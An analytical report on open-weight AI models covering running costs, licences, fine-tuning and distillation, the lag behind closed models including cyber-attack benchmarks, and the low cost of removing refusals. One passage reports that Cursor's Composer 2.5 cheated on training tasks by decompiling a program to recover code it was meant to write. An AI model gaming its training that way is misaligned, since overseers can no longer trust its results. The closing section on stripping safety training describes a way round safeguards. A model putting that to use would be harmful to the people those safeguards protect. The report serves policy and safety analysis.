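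The second option is to rent a server with data-centre GPUs. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory, so eight of them can hold Muse Spark Open at 8 bits. Solaiman and colleagues priced these chips at about $32,000 each in early 2025, or $256,000 for eight, excluding the rest of the server. Renting eight at $3 per GPU-hour, the top of the range Denain and Wu used for training runs, would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,300 a month. K3 needs 14 of these GPUs, which in practice means renting two eight-GPU servers for twice the price. The $3 rate is an assumption, and someone renting a single server at short notice may pay more. But a renter can stop at any time, so four hours with Muse Spark Open would cost about $100.

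Commercial hosts charge by the token. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, found seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot AI released the weights. Most charged the same as Moonshot AI, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The closest guide to the price of Muse Spark Open is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.2, which Enterprise DNA's *Muse Spark 1.2* lists at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens.

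| | Muse Spark Open | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying 512 GB Mac Studios | $44,600 for two | $89,200 for four |
| Renting H200s at $3 an hour each | $17,300 a month for eight | $34,600 a month for sixteen |
| Host's price per million tokens, input / output | $1.25 / $4.25 (price of Muse Spark 1.2) | $3 / $15 |

Hosts can charge so little because they serve many people at once. A host that pays $48 an hour for sixteen GPUs and earns only the $15 per million output tokens would break even at 3.2 million tokens an hour, or about 890 per second. A few dozen users might use that many, though one person couldn't. The server can read a block of parameters once and use it for all the tokens that need it at that moment. With a mixture-of-experts model, this works well only when there are many users, because their tokens are split among different experts.

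Owning the machines is hard to justify on price alone. Spread over three years, Meta's pair costs about $1,240 a month before electricity. Generating 30 tokens per second without a break, it would produce 78 million tokens a month. Meta would charge about $330 for that much output from Muse Spark 1.2, or $720 with four input tokens for every output token.

People may have other reasons to pay more. Solaiman and colleagues list privacy, a model version that never changes, and unrestricted fine-tuning. They also point out that nobody may be able to monitor a model on a private machine, which would appeal to someone planning to misuse it. A host receives every prompt and can close an account. A company renting out a bare server usually knows who is paying but doesn't handle the prompts.

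### One user and a fleet of agents

Suppose a user has K3 write 50,000 tokens a day, about a short novel every day or two, and read four times as many. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, uses far more tokens. The table compares this user with agents that each write 30 tokens per second all month and read four times as many as they write.

| Monthly use | One user | One agent | 1,000 agents |
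|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 1.5 million | 78 million | 78 billion |
| Input tokens | 6 million | 311 million | 311 billion |
| Cost at K3's prices | $40 | $2,100 | $2.1 million |
| Cost at Muse Spark 1.2's prices | $14 | $720 | $720,000 |

The fleet costs about 52,000 times as much as the single user. Discounts for repeated input lower the cost somewhat, since agents often reread the same files and instructions. Meta charges $0.15 instead of $1.25 per million input tokens when its servers have already processed the text and kept the results. If the lower price applied to all the input, the bottom-right figure would fall to about $380,000. Buying a pair of Mac Studios for each agent would cost about $45 million.

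Money may not be enough to run a model, because the chips also have to be available. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it introduced K3, when demand exceeded its computing capacity. The blogger scaling01 argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that in a contest between two countries, the number and quality of their chips would determine how many copies of a model each could run and how fast.

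Many uses need only one copy of a model, such as researching how it works, summarizing a law firm's confidential documents, or getting instructions for making a weapon and help with the steps that go wrong. At a host's prices, the output from a hundred conversations in which K3 writes 20,000 tokens each would cost $30. If hosts refused to answer, renting two servers for a few days would cost a few thousand dollars. High running costs therefore offer little protection against this kind of misuse, as long as the model can give useful help.

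A fleet is necessary when the effect depends on volume or speed. Examples are holding fraudulent conversations with thousands of people at once, searching many computer networks for weaknesses, and doing the work of a company's whole engineering staff. Releasing the weights removes the developer's control over these uses too, but they still require a lot of compute, which is one reason control of chips could itself become a source of power. A smaller group of agents can do the same work more slowly. Ten agents would need 100 months to write as much as 1,000 agents write in one. The delay matters a lot if defenders can repair a weakness in the meantime.

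### Frontier performance on consumer hardware

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that frontier performance became available on a single high-end gaming GPU within a year. Under the memory rule, a gaming GPU with 32 GB of memory can hold a model of about 53 billion parameters at 4 bits. K3 needs more than 50 times that much memory and Muse Spark Open about 15 times, so the finding depends on small models catching up to frontier performance.

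Capable small models include Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which needs about 16 GB of memory at 4 bits, and Google's Gemma 4 31B, which needs about 19 GB. Xataka's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra (256 GB), análisis*, a report on more than a month of testing, finds that current open models program, summarise, translate and reason well enough for regular work. That is a practical judgement, and confirming Epoch AI's finding for 2026 would require comparing the scores of such small models with those of the best models of late 2025, preferably on tests their developers hadn't trained them for.

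The largest open-weight models have become more expensive to run. DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion parameters in December 2024, and K3 had more than four times as many 19 months later. K3 stores its parameters at 4 bits instead of V3's 8, so the largest open-weight release now needs roughly twice as much memory as the largest at the end of 2024. Memory for a Mac Studio also costs almost four times as much per gigabyte as it did in March 2025.

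Epoch AI's finding looks better if "consumer hardware" includes any computer a person can order from a shop. The Mac Studio that ran GLM-5.2 at 17 tokens per second was such a machine, and it could be bought for $9,499 in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* tested newer models on a 256 GB version costing about $12,300 and a smaller Nvidia-based computer costing about $10,000. Few households would spend that much on a computer, but a small business or a determined individual could afford it. The finding may well still hold for small models on a gaming GPU, but it doesn't hold for the largest released models, which need several very expensive desktops or a server.

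### What the licences restrict

Anyone who sells access to a model also has to follow the developer's licence. DeepSeek generally uses terms similar to the MIT licence, which lets others host and sell the work freely. Meta and Moonshot AI have kept more control, partly to earn money from other companies' hosting.

According to Financial Express, the $20 million threshold for hosts in Muse Spark Open's licence is based on the gross revenue of a business and its affiliates over the previous 12 months, including income unrelated to the model. The licence allows people to distil smaller models from Muse Spark Open. Meta says many developers can use the model for free, and it has already announced several hosts, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq.

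Moonshot AI's terms have become stricter. Large companies using Kimi K2 only had to display the model's name in their products. Under K3's licence, which Willison quotes, companies that run a "Model as a Service" business and have more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement before using K3 "for any commercial purpose". Read literally, this requires an agreement even for internal use.

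The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* explains that the definition of such a business covers giving outsiders meaningful control over a model's inputs, parameters or training data. It excludes products that only use the model for particular features and services that pass requests on to another host. Graham and Xu call the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. They also see a political risk for Moonshot AI, because American hosts now need a commercial agreement with a Chinese company, and the US government could regulate these agreements if it wants to discourage the use of Chinese models.

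These terms are effective against companies with a public business, because the developer can see what they sell and sue them, but much less so against someone willing to break them. Mixpeek describes Muse Spark Open's download page as gated, which on Hugging Face means users must accept the conditions before they can download the files. Someone who has accepted them can still give a copy to someone who hasn't. The developer would then have to discover the breach, identify who was responsible and find a court with authority over them.

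The hosting terms also depend mainly on whether a company sells access to the model, not on how many copies it runs. A manufacturer could run thousands of copies of K3 for its own staff without an agreement, while a cloud company that sold access to a few dozen customers would need one. A criminal group running its own agents wouldn't be selling access, so the terms wouldn't apply to it. The group would still have to pay for the GPUs, and the company renting them out could cut it off.

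## What others can build on released weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can continue training from where the developer stopped, paying only for the additional training. That training has cost from about $14 to tens of millions of dollars.

### Reinforcement learning on a published base

DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the version of V3 that had gone through pre-training but not post-training. It had already published those weights, so another company with enough chips could have attempted the same thing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment called R1-Zero, which used reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A program marked the answers, and the training algorithm compared each one with the rest of its group:

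advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already gets some answers right.

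V3-Base was good enough to improve substantially with further training. It started at 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, and reached 77.9% after about 5.3 million attempts at training questions. DeepSeek's published cost for R1, $294,000, is about 5% of V3's training cost. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the base model's potential partly to its pre-training data, which included a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning.

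### Using a released model as a teacher

After training R1, DeepSeek passed on much of the model's ability with far less compute by distilling it into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the Qwen models. For comparison, the last row shows Alibaba's own instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, with scores from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

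| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no R1 outputs) | 32 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |

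Smaller distilled models score lower, especially on harder tests. The smallest scores 10 points below the largest on MATH, but 44 points below it on AIME. The 7-billion-parameter model gets twice the AIME score of Alibaba's much larger model, but only equals it on GPQA Diamond's science questions. These require facts as well as reasoning, and a small model probably has less room for facts. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

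Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model for one pass over the roughly 4 billion tokens of R1's output takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or around $1,300 at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the price is low because discovering reasoning methods takes a great deal of reinforcement learning, but using them in another model takes only fine-tuning.

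Muennighoff and colleagues tested how little fine-tuning would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini model write its reasoning for each one. They discarded badly formatted questions and any that two Qwen2.5 models could already solve, then chose 1,000 examples across 50 subjects. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour.

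The resulting model, s1-32B, solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with eight before. The team raised this to 17 with a technique it called budget forcing. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the software added the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work. s1-32B scored 56.7% on AIME, ahead of the 44.6% scored by o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, but trailed it on GPQA Diamond by 59.6% to 73.3%.

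The $14 doesn't include the cost of collecting the examples, and choosing them well mattered. Models trained on 1,000 random examples did much worse on AIME, while training on all 59,000 was little better than training on the chosen 1,000. Only 53.6% of the chosen examples had correct answers, so the model probably learned mainly to reason at length and check itself. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on this experiment, concludes that the reasoning ability was already latent in the pre-trained weights.

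The s1 team later replaced the Gemini examples with ones from DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Google can stop selling access to Gemini or hide its reasoning, but DeepSeek can't withdraw R1 from people who already have the weights. Those people can also train other models on R1's next-token probabilities, not just its text.

### A commercial model built on Kimi K2.5

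Cursor, an American company that makes AI software for programmers, launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026. The company named Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 as the base only after users found references to Kimi and asked about them, eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued pre-training the model on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks inside a close copy of its own product.

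Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's K2.5, using far more compute than went into s1 or the distilled Qwen models. In The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson says that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base. Epoch AI estimates that training K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Cursor would have added about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as Moonshot AI used.

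Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, again starting from K2.5. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor said its added training made up 85% of the compute budget. If K2.5 accounts for the other 15%, Cursor added about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as Epoch AI estimates for all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training. At V3's cost per operation, the added training would cost about $30 million for Composer 2 and $55 million for Composer 2.5. These cost estimates are rough because Cursor used newer chips and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does.

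Composer 2's gain over K2.5 depends on the test. On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored 61.3% and K2.5 scored 36.0%, but Cursor built that test from its own engineers' coding sessions and trained Composer 2 in the software that runs it. On the public Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scored 61.7%, which was 14 points above Cursor's measurement of K2.5 and 11 points above the score Moonshot AI had reported. On SWE-bench Multilingual, another public coding test, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, which was 8.6 points above Cursor's measurement of K2.5 (65.1%) but 0.7 points above Moonshot AI's (73.0%).

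Composer 2.5 raised the SWE-bench Multilingual score to 79.8%. In outside testing, it ranked third on the Coding Agent Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Four months after Moonshot AI released K2.5, another company had turned it into one of the best coding models available.

Outsiders may not know how many models are built on open weights. When Cursor launched the first Composer in October 2025, Willison noted that one of the company's researchers had avoided a direct question about whether it came from an open-weight base. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger later called it "a miss" that the Composer 2 announcement didn't mention its base model, Kimi K2.5. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi, didn't object to Cursor using the model and said Cursor had access to it through an authorised commercial partnership.

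### Judging a release by what it can become

Tests on release day measure what a model can do with the methods available then, but the weights stay in circulation as methods improve. Some critics of open-weight releases therefore argue that developers should judge a model by what others could later make it do.

Qwen2.5 is an example of the problem. Alibaba released it in 2024, so nobody testing it then could have used the s1 method, which Muennighoff and colleagues published in January 2025. Giving the original model more attempts wouldn't have revealed the same ability, because when the s1 team had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, it still couldn't match s1-32B.

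Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mostly makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. One test is to compare the model's average score with the share of problems it solves in at least one of several attempts. If training only improved reliability, the average would rise while that share stayed flat. Both rose during Composer 2's training, which suggests that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, though this is one company's result in one field. Even a gain in reliability alone matters for judging risk, because someone who can't check the answers has little use for a model that is right one time in 16.

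The large gains so far are mostly in fields where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek reported that R1 improved little on V3 in software engineering because running the tests took too long for large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor solved this problem a year later with clusters that can each run hundreds of thousands of simulated computers. DeepSeek also said that writing has no reliable automatic check. Skills that need a laboratory experiment to verify should be hard to train for the same reason, although a developer can still copy them from a stronger model if one exists. Epoch AI regards reasoning models as an unusually large advance, so another jump like Qwen2.5's may not come soon.

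A developer can allow for part of this by fine-tuning its own model with the best known methods before deciding whether to release it. It can't test methods that nobody has invented yet, so it would need some measure of the base model's potential. Training compute is one candidate. Another is how accurately the model predicts text, and some evidence for this comes from Cursor, which gave a smaller Qwen model three amounts of extra pre-training on code, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted code beforehand, the more reward it earned afterwards. Three versions of one model are weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that a strong base will gain more from later methods.

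Further training can also remove a model's refusals and introduce habits that the original developer never saw. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model found ways to cheat on some of its training tasks. In one case, it decompiled a program to recover code it was supposed to write itself. Moonshot AI's tests of K2.5 couldn't have covered the behaviour of a model that another company trained months later.

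### The next base model

In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the investor Alessio Fanelli called released models "a GPU donation to the public". A company could spend a thousand dollars on fine-tuning instead of $20 million on training. But he also warned that people who copy a finished model without learning the process behind it soon fall behind again. That warning has held up better than his prediction that open models would stay at around 7 to 70 billion parameters, which turned out to be wrong.

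Composer 2 had the same 1.04 trillion parameters as K2.5, with 32 billion active per token, and Cursor thought the model was probably smaller than closed models of similar ability. For its next model, Cursor chose to train a much larger network from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's total, the new model would need about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. K2.5's original training used about 1.5% of that, so reusing it would have saved little compute even if all of it had carried over to the larger network.

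Cursor got past the training barrier by partnering with SpaceXAI, which provided its Colossus 2 data centre. Cursor says the data centre has the equivalent of a million H100s. SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, has since bought Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. In July the partners launched Grok 4.5, which they trained on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) quotes Cursor calling it "our most powerful model yet".

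People who have downloaded K2.5 can keep improving it for as long as they have chips, but they can't build an equivalent of Moonshot AI's next model without a large cluster of their own. Control over large clusters would also limit the most compute-intensive work on existing models. Cursor couldn't have built Composer 2.5 or Grok 4.5 without a large cluster, but anyone able to rent 16 GPUs for half an hour could still repeat the s1 training run.

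## How far released models trail the best closed ones

People who can't train the next base model have to wait for somebody to release one. The lag is how long they wait for a given level of capability, and most estimates for 2026 put it between four and eight months.

The lag between open-weight and closed models can be defined in two ways. The backward-looking lag is the time since the best closed model was as capable as today's best open-weight model, which can be worked out from past releases. The forward-looking lag is the time open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, which requires a forecast. If both kinds of model improved at the same steady rate, the two lags would be equal. When closed models improve faster, the forward-looking lag is longer, because open-weight models take longer to make the same gain in capability. Published figures are usually backward-looking,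 but someone who wants to know when today's best capabilities will be free to download needs the forward-looking lag.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Measuring either lag requires a scale. No single benchmark works for long, because the best models eventually score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the ECI, models take the place of students and benchmarks take the place of questions:

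expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%. Its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI fits these numbers to all the available scores at once, so models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, and a model at 158 would score 69%.

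The results are fairly uncertain. Epoch AI scores Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, at 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5, released the same week, scores 158.2, which is inside that interval.

### Kimi K3's standing in July 2026

Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) claimed that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. It cited tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) in which K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot AI's own results, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12, by scaling01's count. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

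Using early results from Epoch AI and Moonshot AI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That score falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier, so K3 reached that level four to five months after closed models did. Comparing smoothed trend lines instead of individual releases gives a lag of about six months.

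For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, as the frontier. Epoch AI had no ECI score for it, so scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's version of the index and got 161. The table shows when Chinese developers would reach that level if their past trends continued.

| Trend | Reaches 161 | Months after Mythos Preview | 90% range |
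|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1–10.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6–12.5 |
| Leading Chinese models together | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 | 8.7–14.4 |

Simple arithmetic nearly reproduces the figure for Moonshot AI. K3 was 5.5 points short of Mythos Preview, and Moonshot AI had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so it would need almost five more months to close the gap. Mythos Preview was already more than three months old when K3 appeared, so the total lag is about eight months. The backward-looking figure leaves out Mythos Preview because K3 hadn't reached its level.

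These forecasts extrapolate from a small number of releases, and the starting date is debatable. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, and counting from then would add six weeks to the lag.

The choice of index makes a bigger difference. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found a backward-looking lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months for K3. That index gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, so scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness, not general ability. A company choosing a coding assistant might reasonably prefer the shorter figure, but that figure is weak evidence of how K3 compares in fields the index barely covers.

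### Averages over many releases

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, between January 2023 and October 2025. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points.

For each day of the later period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model wasn't significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This is a generous test. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

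The stricter figure fits the 8-point gap better, because OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart and came out eight and a half months apart. The one-month increase since the earlier study is also small compared with the two-month difference between definitions of catching up.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, then drops suddenly. K2.6 scored lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old when K2.6 came out and more than six months old by 28 May. An estimate made on the day of a major release, like the one for K3, therefore tends to be lower than an average over several months.

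Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, asked how long open-weight developers took to match the first important closed model of each technical era. They dated the reasoning era from OpenAI's o1-preview, which a later version of DeepSeek-R1 matched after 8.5 months, and the current era of agents from Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

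That conclusion depends on the starting model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open-weight developers needed six months to pass GPT-5.2. The 8.5-month figure is also questionable, because the original R1 had matched o1-preview on several benchmarks after 4.3 months. With only three eras to compare, the evidence for a regular halving is weak.

### Public and private tests

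CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro shortly after its release in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table shows some of CAISI's results. PortBench, which CAISI built and hasn't published, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, and ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning.

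| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro was within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on the public tests and more than 30 points behind it on the other two. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score, which makes a faulty setup unlikely.

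Tuning to public tests is one explanation. A developer can create training tasks that closely resemble a published benchmark, or fail to remove its questions from the training data. The public tests in the table are also easier. When all good models score above 90% on a benchmark, it can't separate them well, even if nobody has trained for it.

The same pattern appears across a wider set of 17 benchmarks. In spring 2026, open-weight models reached a given score 4–6 months later than closed models on public benchmarks and 8–10 months later on private ones. The lag is the time between the first closed model passing a threshold, such as 50%, and the first open-weight model doing the same. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

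The 8–10 month estimate may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and errors in a host's setup can lower the scores. Closed developers have also had partial access to some of the private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, had access to FrontierMath. But developers train for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, so the lag could be longer in ordinary work than on any benchmark. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although K3 may score higher on their own combined tests.

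CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter overall lag. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, and both were at most two months old. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

### The lag on cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the closed Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks from start to finish without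 human help. On these, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than narrow tasks.

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

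On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI reported a lag of 6–7 months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. It used a cyber version of the ECI, which combines about fifteen benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*). Most of these measure how well a model can build exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. AISI's tasks cover a wider range of skills, so Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't prove that the lag grew over the summer. Epoch AI's list of studies on open-weight models had no later estimate as of 26 November.

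| Measured by | Tests | Open-weight model | Backward-looking lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI, January 2023–October 2025 | best available | 3 |
| Epoch AI | ECI, January–May 2026 | best available | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| scaling01 | preliminary ECI | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| CAISI | five fields, some tests private | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI | several fields, some tests private | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
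| AISI | narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 |
| Epoch AI | cyber version of the ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

### Closed models that developers hold back

All these measurements count the lag from when a closed model becomes known to outsiders, but its developer may have had it for much longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. Counting from the end of training would add about seven months to the lag in the first case and nearly four in the second.

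The comparison leaves out models that outside testers never get to use. Epoch AI says this is one reason its estimate may be too low, since closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. scaling01 suspects that this explains much of K3's apparent catch-up. But open-weight developers also need time between training and release, so a fair comparison would have to count from the end of training on both sides, and outsiders rarely know those dates.

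### What a few months of progress can include

One of AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, about as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it roughly level with the frontier in November 2025. About eight months later, in July 2026, the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), and the best of them completed the whole attack in six or seven attempts out of ten.

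K3 averaged 17 steps in the same test and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so real networks should be harder. Still, an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one success. The gap was wider in a test of exploits for the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The most capable closed models built exploits that could run any code on the target for 20 of 41 flaws on average, while K3 couldn't do so for any.

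A typical lag also makes a large difference to the length of task a model can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February estimate by AISI that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the frontier can complete tasks about 55% as long as the frontier model can, and a model seven months behind can complete tasks about 36% as long.

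Users can make up some of the difference by letting a model use more tokens on each task. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete cyber tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, so the extra tokens gave a gain equal to about ten months of progress. An open-weight model might gain less, and GLM-5.2 stalled on AISI's network despite a limit of 100 million tokens. But tokens from open-weight models are often cheap. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

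Progress can be just as fast outside cybersecurity. On an Epoch AI test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open-weight models were about seven months behind, which would equal a gap of about 36 percentage points if the best score had risen at a steady rate.

### What would lengthen or shorten the lag

The lag measures how long the training barrier delays wide access to a capability. It would probably grow if the compute gap widened, or if developers kept their best closed models private, which would prevent rivals from studying or distilling them. Open-weight developers can also delay access themselves. Moonshot AI released K3's weights 11 days after it launched the model as a service, and Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was holding back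 GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. If every leading developer stopped releasing weights, the forward-looking lag would never end.

Easier distillation, a faster spread of research ideas or a slowdown at the leading companies would narrow the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones. A company with frontier-scale compute could nearly close it by publishing its best model. Further training by other companies, like Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5, can also narrow the gap after a release.

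## The cost of removing safety training compared with the cost of training

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further to remove its refusals. In the published cases, removing refusals took no more than about $500 of computing time, for models that cost millions of dollars to train. The most durable countermeasure so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, which works better for biology than for hacking.

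### Why removal takes so little compute

Safety training uses far fewer examples than pre-training and mostly leaves a model's existing knowledge intact. Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore only has to change how the model responds, without teaching it any chemistry or programming.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) compares three families of fine-tuned models with the original models. Fine-tuning always took less than 10% of the original training compute. It made a large difference on some narrow tasks, but fine-tuning doesn't usually add or remove much general ability, so safety training leaves much of what a model could already do intact.

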